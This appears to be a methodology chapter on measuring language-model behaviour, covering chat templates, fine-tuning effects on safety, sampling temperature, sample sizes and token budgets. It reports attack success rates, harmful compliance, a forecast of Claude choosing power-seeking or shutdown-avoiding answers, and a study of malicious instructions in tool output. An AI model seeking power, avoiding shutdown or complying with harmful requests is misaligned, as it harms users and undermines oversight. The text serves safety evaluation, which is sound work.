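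Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the template's effect to long-winded replies. On another dataset they limited replies to 15 tokens, and an opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses more than half of those. But the short limit may not explain the whole effect, because in a version that also asked for supporting evidence and allowed 200 tokens, Llama 2 scored 14.9 per cent on the general-knowledge questions with its template and 52.6 per cent without it.

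Which frame scored higher could also depend on the length of the prompt. With one document, the Llama 3 chat model scored 4.1 per cent in plain text, where it often wrote random text, and 16.5 per cent in its template. With ten documents, it scored 58.6 per cent in plain text and 50.1 per cent in the template.

The training effect is hard to interpret even in plain text. The prompt told models to reply "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain the answer. Base models rarely did so and often answered correctly from memory, which the scoring rewarded. They kept their advantage when Cuconasu and colleagues removed this instruction, so their failure to follow it was not the whole explanation.

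A larger comparison includes all four results. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predicted people's choices in bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games. For each decision, they compared the model's probabilities for the possible choices with the person's choice. They then counted which model in each pair predicted better.

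| Format | Base wins for each chat win | Share won by base models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its usual format | 9.7 | 91% |
| Both in plain text | 5.0 | 83% |
| Both in the chat template | 5.3 | 84% |

Base models have the advantage in both frames, which is strong evidence that training affected the predictions. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the weights, not the prompt format. The weights do explain the direction of the advantage, but the usual comparison nearly doubles the ratio of wins. The ratios may also cover somewhat different pairs, because the researchers excluded a pair if either model put too little probability on the permitted choices.

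Their plain text also had a frame, because every prompt ended with the start of a structured data record so that the next token would be the decision. When the researchers replaced this ending with simpler ones, such as "Answer:", the total probability the base models gave to the permitted choices fell from about 90 per cent to below 10. As in the sycophancy study, base and chat models were comparable only because both frames had the same carefully chosen ending.

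In a smaller check on Qwen2.5 models, the direction of the result similarly held across frames, but its size varied. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely models' preferences matched a reference ranking. Chat models matched the ranking better than base models in both frames at every model size, but the template greatly increased the measured margin for two of the chat models.

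### Training in one template and testing in another

The comparisons so far have changed only the test frame, but researchers who train a model themselves can also choose the training frame. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems in each of five prompt formats, then tested every version in all five. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an answer GPT-4 judged very harmful, for two of the formats.

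| Mathematics training | Tested in plain text | Tested in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| In plain text | 40.1 | 7.8 |
| In chat format | 34.1 | 11.0 |

Harmless training in either format made the model less safe in both. Within each column, the model was least safe when its training format matched the test format, although the six-point difference in plain text is only about twice its standard error. But the chat-trained model gave more harmful answers in plain text than in chat. Comparing the two columns within a row would hide the effect of matching, because the model was already less safe in plain text before this training.

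The effect was larger with a safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful answers. The rate was 18.1 per cent when Lyu and colleagues used this prompt in both training and testing, but 1.1 per cent when they trained in chat format without it and added it only for testing. With the second arrangement, the mathematics score fell only from 33.5 to 30.0 per cent. The researchers recommend this arrangement to developers and found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Mistral model.

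*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the probabilities of a larger teacher. The students were chat models that already refused most harmful requests, and the training data contained ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded, according to an automatic judge.

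| Student and test format | Before distillation | Distilled without the template | Distilled with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, chat template | 12 | 30 | 40 |
| Llama 3B, no template | 35 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemma 2B, chat template | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Gemma 2B, no template | 18 | 35 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B, chat template | 18 | 18 | 31 |
| Qwen 3B, no template | 34 | 38 | 39 |

Before distillation, all three students were less safe without the template. This fits Leong and colleagues' account, in which part of a chat model's safe behavior depends on the template's tokens. When tested with the template, all three were also safer if they had been distilled without it. Budathoki and colleagues therefore suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it.

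Testing without the template shows a weakness in that advice. Llama still did better when distilled without the template, but Qwen did no better and Gemma did worse. On SORRY-Bench, another benchmark, the advantage reversed for Qwen. A developer who tested only in the template could conclude that the Gemma student had kept nearly all its caution, even though its rate without the template had almost doubled. This matters most for downloadable models, because anyone who runs one can omit the template.

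A prompt without the chat template can also take more than one form. Budathoki and colleagues used a plain-text task format for the results above, and separately tested the harmful request on its own. The Gemma student distilled in plain text complied with 35 per cent of requests in the task format but only 16 per cent of the bare requests.

A further experiment varied the student's and the teacher's templates separately. For Gemma, the success rates on SORRY-Bench were:

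| | Teacher without the template | Teacher with the template |
|---|---|---|
| Student without the template | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Student with the template | 18.3% | 51.4% |

Nearly all the damage required both the teacher's and the student's templates, although Budathoki and colleagues describe the student's template as the main cause. Adding the student's template lowered the rate by 0.9 points when the teacher had none and raised it by 34.5 points when the teacher had one. The formulas from the start of this section therefore give an interaction of 35.3 points. On HarmBench, the Llama student also became much less safe when the two formats matched, whether or not they included the template. Perhaps a student learns more from a teacher that uses the same format, and so loses more of its earlier caution. Comparing how much the matched and mismatched students improved at ordinary tasks would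 test this.

### A base model inside a chat template

The weakest part of the two-by-two design is the base model inside the chat template, because many base models were not trained on the template's special tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that its Qwen3 base model produced gibberish in this condition. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a base model whose embeddings for two chat markers are all zeros because the developers trained them only at the chat stage. The model cannot read the markers, so a low score inside the template would not be evidence about the abilities that chat training added.

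Plain text is also unusual input for a chat model, but the model was pre-trained on it. The two frame effects therefore measure different things. The base model's effect may reflect difficulty processing unknown symbols, while the chat model's may reflect its response to a missing cue. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so it includes both influences.

Researchers can check whether the template confuses the base model by reporting the share of usable replies in each of the four conditions. If the base model writes gibberish in the template, they should report that condition as unmeasured. They can also test both models with a plain dialogue frame, whose labels are words a base model knows, or with the same few solved examples before each question. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* suggests solved examples as a fairer comparison but does not test them.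 These frames are easier for a base model to read, but they measure the effect of a conversation or of examples, not of the special tokens.

For some model families, developers also publish the versions between the base model and the finished chat model. Researchers can then compare two versions that have both learned the template, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar tokens. In the sycophancy study, the earliest chat-trained version of Tülu-3 gave in to objections most often, and the next stage of training reduced the tendency. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at each stage. These comparisons cannot show what changed in the first stage, when the model learned the template and the assistant's behaviour together.

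## Setting the temperature and the number of samples

The studies described so far used different sampling settings. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature zero), *As a Language Model* used a temperature of 0.8, and Schreiber and Goldstein used 1.0. A behaviour that appears in a tenth of replies at one of these settings can be much more common at another, or disappear at temperature zero. At a given temperature, the number of samples determines how rare a behaviour the study could have detected.

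### What temperature does to a rate

Suppose that at some point in a reply the model has only two possible next tokens, and gives the less likely one a probability of 10 per cent at temperature 1. Under the softmax formula, a temperature of T raises the ratio between the two probabilities to the power 1/T:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

The odds at temperature 1 are 1 to 9. At 0.5 they fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 per cent, and at 2 they rise to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. At zero, the software always picks the other token. The table gives the same calculation for four starting probabilities.

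| Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0 | At 0.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 5.9% | 33% |
| 45% | 0% | 40% | 47% |
| 55% | 100% | 60% | 53% |

Greedy decoding can therefore hide a difference between two models or exaggerate it. If training doubles the probability of an option from 10 to 20 per cent, a greedy test shows no change. If training raises it from 45 to 55 per cent, the model goes from never choosing that option to always choosing it in a greedy test.

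A behaviour can usually begin in more than one way, which makes greedy results harder to interpret. Suppose a first token that begins a refusal has a probability of 40 per cent, and the rest is split equally among six tokens that begin helpful answers. Under greedy decoding the model always refuses, but it would help in 60 per cent of replies at temperature 1 and about 27 per cent at 0.5. The two-way formula applies to individual tokens, so a researcher can't use it to convert a measured refusal rate from one temperature to another.

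The effect compounds over a reply. If a behaviour requires three choices in a row, each with a probability of 10 per cent at temperature 1, it occurs once in 1,000 replies at that temperature, about twice in a million at 0.5, and once in 64 at 2. Early tokens matter most because the model conditions every later token on them. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing. They sampled from seven chat models at temperature 2. When a model had refused a prompt under greedy decoding, any one sample was usually still a refusal, but for a substantial minority of these prompts, at least one of ten samples was a coherent reply that did not refuse.

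Greedy decoding gives roughly the model's most likely reply, though it can miss the most likely one because a less likely first token may lead to a much more predictable continuation. But even the most likely reply may be rare. If the top token has a probability of 90 per cent at each of 20 steps, sampling at temperature 1 produces that exact sequence only 12 per cent of the time. People who use a model at a temperature above zero draw from the other replies too. For example, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1, also the maximum, for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service.

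### When the same request gets different decisions

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often sampling changes whether a model refuses. He gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, using its native template, no system prompt and a limit of 512 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request counts as a flip if its replies do not all have the same label. The table shows the share of requests that flipped among the five replies at each temperature.

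| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

A move from refusal to partial help counts as a flip, so a flip is not necessarily a change from safe to harmful. Over all 20 replies per prompt, 24.9 per cent of prompts flipped. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the figure fell to 11.4 per cent. The models did not comply more at higher temperatures. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, and he suspects this is because the replies were less coherent.

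Flip rates also depend on how many replies the researcher draws for each prompt. If each reply has a 5 per cent chance of an unusual label, the prompt will flip 23 per cent of the time with five replies and 64 per cent of the time with twenty. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of replies per prompt.

Some of the flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 of the prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. That accounts for at least nine of the model's 81 flips at that temperature. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Researchers can measure this noise by having the judge score a few hundred replies twice.

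For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of all five replies 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.0. These figures are slightly inflated because the single reply is one of the five that determine the majority. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

The majority label is also the wrong measure for many safety claims. A prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in five has the same majority label as one that never does, but a user can ask again. In 454 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. Larsen calculates that these combinations needed a median of two attempts to produce a compliant reply. The calculation leaves out prompts whose harmful replies are too rare to appear in 20 samples.

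### How far accuracy moves with the seed and the settings

In mathematics tests, changing only the random seed can change a score by more than many published improvements do. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on three benchmarks. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper describes this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but with 30 independently answered questions the standard deviation cannot be much above 9, so the larger figures are more likely the gap between the best and worst runs.

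They then varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, and averaged the scores over several seeds. The averages still differed by up to 15 points between temperatures. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. In a similar sweep of top-p, with the temperature at 0.8, scores varied by up to 8 points. Higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without making it less stable.

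Part of these swings is due to chance. If single AIME runs have a standard deviation of about six points and each average covers ten runs, the best of eleven settings will beat the worst by about six points even if the setting has no effect. The largest such gap among nine models will be wider. An 8-point swing across top-p settings could therefore be mostly noise, and the general trend across models is better evidence that top-p matters. Noise alone is unlikely to produce a 15-point swing across temperatures.

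Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times and tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model. Tuning is appropriate for showing what a model can do, if the researcher tunes on questions that are not in the test. It would be a mistake in a study of how often a model misbehaves, because picking the setting with the highest or lowest rate would determine the result.

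Repeated runs also show how reliable a ranking is. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every test 30 times. On a question-answering benchmark, the best prompting strategy beat its closest rival in 77 per cent of paired runs, and the best model did so in 88 per cent. A researcher who ran each of the two strategies once would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one score higher.

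### How many samples a rate requires

If a behaviour occurs in a share q of replies, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is

P(no cases) = (1 − q)ⁿ

A behaviour with a rate of 1 per cent therefore has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 samples. When a test finds no cases, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of q at which the probability of finding no cases is 5 per cent, which is about 3/n.

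| Samples | Chance of missing a 1% behaviour | Upper limit on the rate after zero cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Finding zero cases in 100 replies does not rule out a rate of 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 replies with no cases.

Comparing two rates takes more samples than detecting one. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 2,300 independent replies in each condition. Many comparisons between frames use far fewer, so they can detect large changes in common behaviours but not the doubling of a rare one.

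The judge's errors also limit what a large sample can show. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of real cases, the upper limit after zero detections rises from 3/n to about 3.75/n. If it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless replies, it will flag about 15 of 3,000 replies even when the model never misbehaves. For rare behaviours, someone should read every flagged reply and a sample of the others.

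### Dividing the effort between prompts and samples

The arithmetic above assumes that the replies are independent and come from the population the claim is about. Three thousand replies to one prompt can put a tight limit on the rate of a behaviour for that prompt, but they provide almost no information about the rate for another prompt, because some wordings produce the behaviour in most replies and others never do.

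Let m be the number of prompts, drawn at random from the kind the researcher wants to describe, and let k be the number of replies to each. The variance of the estimated average rate is then

variance = B/m + W/(mk)

B is the variance of the true rates between prompts, and W is the average variance of single replies to the same prompt. Extra replies per prompt reduce only the W term, but extra prompts reduce both terms. The table shows three ways to spend 1,000 replies when the average rate is 10 per cent and B and W are equal.

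| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |

With 10 prompts, the error is about seven times as large as with 1,000, for the same number of replies. If new prompts cost nothing, the best plan for estimating an average is one reply per prompt. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a reply, because someone has to write and check it, the best number of replies per prompt is about

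k = √(c × W/B)

If B and W are equal and a prompt costs as much as 25 replies, this gives five replies per prompt. A pilot study with perhaps 50 prompts and ten replies to each can provide rough values for B and W.

In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7 per cent over ten runs on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The standard error of that average is 1.5 points for a claim about those 30 questions. If the questions are treated as a sample of competition problems of similar difficulty, the same data give a standard error of about seven points, and a hundred more runs would barely reduce it.

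*ReasonBENCH* found that benchmarks, the systems under test, individual questions and the interactions between these explained most of the variation in scores. Shifts that affected a whole run explained only about 1 per cent. About a quarter remained unexplained, which probably includes much of the randomness in answers to individual questions. So repeated sampling is still useful, but it cannot replace a wide range of questions.

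Some claims require many replies to the same prompt. A researcher who wants to know whether a persistent user could eventually get a dangerous answer needs the rate of dangerous answers for each prompt, not just the average across prompts. The highest rates matter most, and two replies per prompt cannot reliably distinguish a prompt that gets a dangerous answer half the time from one that gets it once in 50.

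### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to observe

A popular product may answer more prompts in an hour than a research team can test in a year. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such risks from a few hundred queries.

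Their method uses each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. They convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The method uses the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it, so they can use 1,000 queries to forecast the most dangerous query among 90,000.

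The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers compared forecasts from small subsets with the highest probability in much larger ones. Most of the tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which software can calculate without sampling. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried.

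The forecasts' average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the 28 per cent that missed must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

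In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each reply contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They ran this test on one model and only for substances where no query in a sample of 100 had reached a probability of one half. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether a query would pass one half at the larger scale.

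They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no system prompt in the evaluation had yet made the bad answer more likely than not. A developer would most need a forecast in those cases. The questions were multiple-choice, so the forecasts might not hold for open-ended conversation.

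All these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source, and the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. The forecasts therefore extend a result to more queries of the same kind. They don't show what would happen if users adapted their requests to the model, or if the frame or temperature changed, since changing either one changes the elicitation probabilities.

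Researchers who can run a model on their own computers have another option. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the harmful share of replies to a single prompt without waiting for harmful replies to occur naturally. It changes the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and weights each harmful reply by

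weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

A harmful reply that is 50 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model counts as one fiftieth of a case. The average of these weights over all the samples, with harmless replies counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful replies that the original model does.

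### Fixed temperatures and unrepeatable zeros

Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) to anything but the default. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gives GPT-5 mini as an example of a model that accepts only a temperature of 1, and quotes the error message. Some later GPT-5 models accept other temperatures only with reasoning switched off.

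An intermediary can hide these restrictions. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, ignores the same settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of rejecting them. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. A script that sets the temperature to zero will run without an error, and the researcher may then report the results as greedy when the model sampled at its default temperature. The researcher can check this quickly by sending one open-ended prompt 20 times, since greedy replies should at least begin in much the same way.

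Providers can also change their defaults. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company changed the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models in 2025. The change removes only very unlikely tokens at each step, but a rare behaviour may begin with one of them. A study that relies on defaults should record the date and any values the provider publishes.

A comparison that includes one of these restricted models cannot use temperature zero or 0.7 throughout. If the restricted model runs at 1, the researcher can run the others at 1 too, which is sensible because a temperature of 1 leaves each model's probabilities unchanged. The top-p defaults may still differ. The researcher can also rerun the models that accept other values at a lower temperature to check whether the ranking depends on temperature.

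Even when a provider accepts temperature zero, replies may not be repeatable, because of the same rounding differences that affect benchmark scores. On a shared service, the rounding also depends on how many requests the computer processes together, which changes with the load from other customers. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted in Willison (2025), concluded that this changing load is the main reason replies vary.

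Larsen found that greedy replies varied between runs on software he ran himself with the usual settings. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy replies for 73.4 per cent of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6 per cent. Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in some tests more. A single greedy run is therefore one sample from a distribution, though whether a model refuses usually stays the same across runs at temperature zero.

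Researchers who run open models can remove most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes the results independent of how many requests the software groups together, but runs about 34 per cent slower on average. The mode also allows a separate seed for each request, so a run at temperature 1 can be repeatable too. The seeds must differ between samples, because a hundred requests with the same prompt and seed would all return the same reply and count as one sample.

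Repeating a run exactly helps other researchers find errors in the code, but it does not make an estimate based on, for example, 30 questions more accurate.

### Settings for each kind of claim

Greedy decoding is useful for checking that the prompts, the stopping rule and the scoring program work. The settings for the main measurement depend on the claim being tested.

| Claim | Temperature and top-p | Prompts and samples |
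|---|---|---|
| The weights can do a task | Tune both for each model on separate questions, then keep them fixed. | Use as many questions as possible, with at least ten runs if there are only a few dozen. |
| The weights hold a piece of knowledge | Start at temperature 1. Try other values if the replies are all alike or incoherent. | Draw ten or more replies per question. Count how often they state a fact and how often they contradict it, because repeated guesses will sometimes be right. |
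| Training changed a tendency | Use temperature 1 and top-p 1 for both versions where possible, and repeat at the product's settings. | Give both versions the same prompts, preferably several hundred, with a few replies to each. |
| Users of a chat product will meet a behaviour | Use the product's own settings, and record the date. | Draw prompts from realistic use, with one or a few replies to each. To show that the rate is below q, plan for at least 3/q prompts with one reply each, and more if any cases are likely to appear. |

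## Setting the token budget

Sampling more replies makes a measured rate more precise, but it doesn't help much if many replies hit the token limit before the part that matters. The missing text might contain the answer to a problem, harmful instructions after a long disclaimer, or a refusal after two paragraphs of apparent help. Truncation is therefore a form of missing data, and it distorts results most when truncated replies differ from complete ones.

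### The range that truncation leaves open

Suppose a researcher draws 200 replies. The software cuts off 40 of them, and 48 of the other 160 show the behaviour under study. The rate among finished replies is 48/160, or 30 per cent. The rate without a limit depends on how the 40 would have ended:

lowest possible rate = 48/200 = 24%

highest possible rate = (48 + 40)/200 = 44%

The width of the range always equals the share of replies cut off, here 20 percentage points. Drawing 2,000 replies with the same limit would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range. In a comparison, the widths of the ranges add up. If the software cuts off 10 per cent of the replies in each of two frames, the true difference between the frames could lie anywhere in a 20-point range. Even if the finished replies differed by 8 points, the true difference could then be a small one in the opposite direction.

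Reading the cut-off replies usually narrows the range. If 15 of the 40 already show the behaviour, the lowest possible rate rises to 63/200, or 31.5 per cent, so the 30 per cent from the finished replies is too low. This works only if later text cannot undo the behaviour. For example, an apology at the end of a reply doesn't remove working instructions for a weapon. But if the behaviour is ending on a wrong answer, an unfinished reply can't be counted either way.

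### Long replies differ from short ones

Many researchers drop the cut-off replies, which biases the result if it is related to reply length, as it usually is. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared the lengths of correct and incorrect replies on six mathematics benchmarks. Short replies were much more likely to be correct, errors were especially common above 10,000 tokens, and replies close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Truncation explains the errors near the limit, but complete replies showed the same trend, probably because harder problems need more work and produce more mistakes. Dropping the longest replies therefore makes a model look more accurate than it is.

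Dropping truncated answers can also inflate a measured refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests in a sentence or two and answers the other 60 at length. If the token limit cuts off 30 of the long answers and the researcher drops them, the measured refusal rate is 40/70, or 57 per cent, instead of 40 per cent.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the token limit for three reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. Lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions, and the size of the loss depended on the model and the benchmark. They recommend a limit large enough to avoid truncation.

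Published scores often don't meet that standard of comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original evaluation settings of 21 reasoning models. Seventeen had a limit of 32,768 tokens, three had about 3,000 (including the two from Liu and colleagues), and one had no reported limit. The three with low limits were all based on Qwen2.5-Math, and Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed such models only 4,096 tokens in their own tests because of the models' design. Researchers cannot always raise the budget, since the prompt and reply together have to fit within the model's context window. A prompt with several long worked examples leaves less room for the answer.

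### Frames that need different amounts of room

A raw continuation often runs past the answer, so one that reaches the token limit may still include everything important. The researcher needs a stop rule to mark where the scored part ends, which might be at the next "User:" label, at a blank line or after the first complete answer. A stop rule can also truncate a good reply, for example by ending a list at the blank line after its first item. It is safer to save the whole continuation and apply the rule afterwards, so someone can check what was removed.

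If hidden reasoning counts toward the token budget, a reasoning model can use the whole budget before it writes any of its answer. The researcher then receives an empty reply. A mathematics scorer marks this reply wrong and a safety judge may mark it harmless, regardless of what the model would have answered with a larger budget.

Because of these different needs, the frame and token budget can vary together. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums from 20 pence to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Nine chat models received the question through a chat interface and could write up to 20,000 tokens. The scoring program took the last number in each reply as the rating. The tenth, the base model Llama-3.1-405B, received a plain dialogue frame in which the user's text stopped just before the rating.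 It could write up to 20 tokens, and the program took the first number.

Each choice suits its own kind of model. The base model might have gone on to invent more questions and ratings if given 20,000 tokens, and a reasoning model would probably never have reached a rating within 20. But the base and chat models differ in training, frame, room to reason and scoring rule, and the base model's prompts came from an earlier version that did not state the odds of winning.

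The token limit matters little for the main finding about the base model, because the model rated gains and losses in the same frame with the same limit, and each rating was a single number that should come at the start of the output. Marks and Vollberg wanted to know whether a model without chat training also rates gains more strongly than equal losses, as eight of the nine chat models did. The base model rated a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32.

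The study has usable ratings for 4,626 of the base model's 4,800 trials. We can use the same kind of bound to check whether the 174 missing ratings could overturn the finding. In the worst case, all 174 are for gains, and the model would have rated each one −50. If the £5 ratings are typical, the average for gains would then fall by less than 7 points, too little to close the 9-point gap. Marks and Vollberg did not keep unusable replies, so nobody can check how many of them ran out of tokens.

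The budgets would matter much more for a claim that chat training strengthens or weakens these reactions. The chat models had enough tokens to generate reasoning before giving a rating, while the base model had to give its rating almost immediately, so a difference in the size of the ratings could come from the extra tokens rather than the training.

The long limit also caused scoring errors. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation in 25 of 2,400 ratings. Fourteen of these wrong numbers were within the permitted scale, so a check for impossible ratings could not detect them. Marks and Vollberg found and corrected the errors by going back to the stored replies.

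### From 300 to 8,192 tokens in safety studies

Two safety studies used very different token limits. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) allowed chat models 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, to respond to a harmful request in their native templates. A classifier then judged whether the reply complied and was harmful. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 8,192 tokens and explained that most replies in such tests are relatively short.

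A limit of 300 tokens is usually enough to show whether a chat model's reply begins with a refusal, but it may be too short to show whether the reply would help a criminal. If a reply opens with a long warning, the dangerous details could come after the cutoff, which would make the measured rate of harmful replies too low. If a reply starts to help but turns into a refusal after the cutoff, the measured rate would be too high. When a study compares several wordings of a request under one limit, these errors cancel out only if the wordings produce replies of similar length and structure.

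Even 8,192 tokens can be too few. Li, Zhen and colleagues tested Seed-OSS-36B in a reasoning mode whose system prompt told the model to finish thinking within 16,384 tokens. If the model had used much more than half of that allowance, the software would have stopped it before it answered. The study judged both the reasoning and the answer, so harmful reasoning would still have counted, but there would have been no answer to judge.

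Other researchers set the limit to suit each model. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in tool output, allowed 1,536 tokens for the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5 families and 4,096 for Seed-OSS "to keep truncation rare". Each model had the same limit in all conditions, and the study compares those conditions rather than ranking the families.

A public benchmark has a stronger reason to use one token limit throughout. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and named comparability as one of its aims. If every team chose its own limit, one attack could appear stronger than another only because the model had more room to write something harmful. But the same limit is not always an equal test, because one that suits a chat model's direct answers can cut off a reasoning model's reply before the answer begins.

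### When success keeps rising

For difficult tasks, any practical token limit may cut off some attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied this with agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Agent budgets often run to millions of tokens because they count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads much of its earlier work at each step.

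*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same amount. For about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks, the agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If the rise is steady, that is a little over five percentage points per doubling, with no obvious budget at which to stop. AISI cautions that its samples show the upward trend but are too small for precise success rates.

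The gains are much smaller on some other tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. The table shows the average gain between the usual budget, or the top of the usual range, and the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
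|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied so much between models that the spread was almost as large as the average, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks depend on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports a rise of about 25 per cent on software tasks, measured from 1 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains because most of the improvement comes before the top of the usual range.

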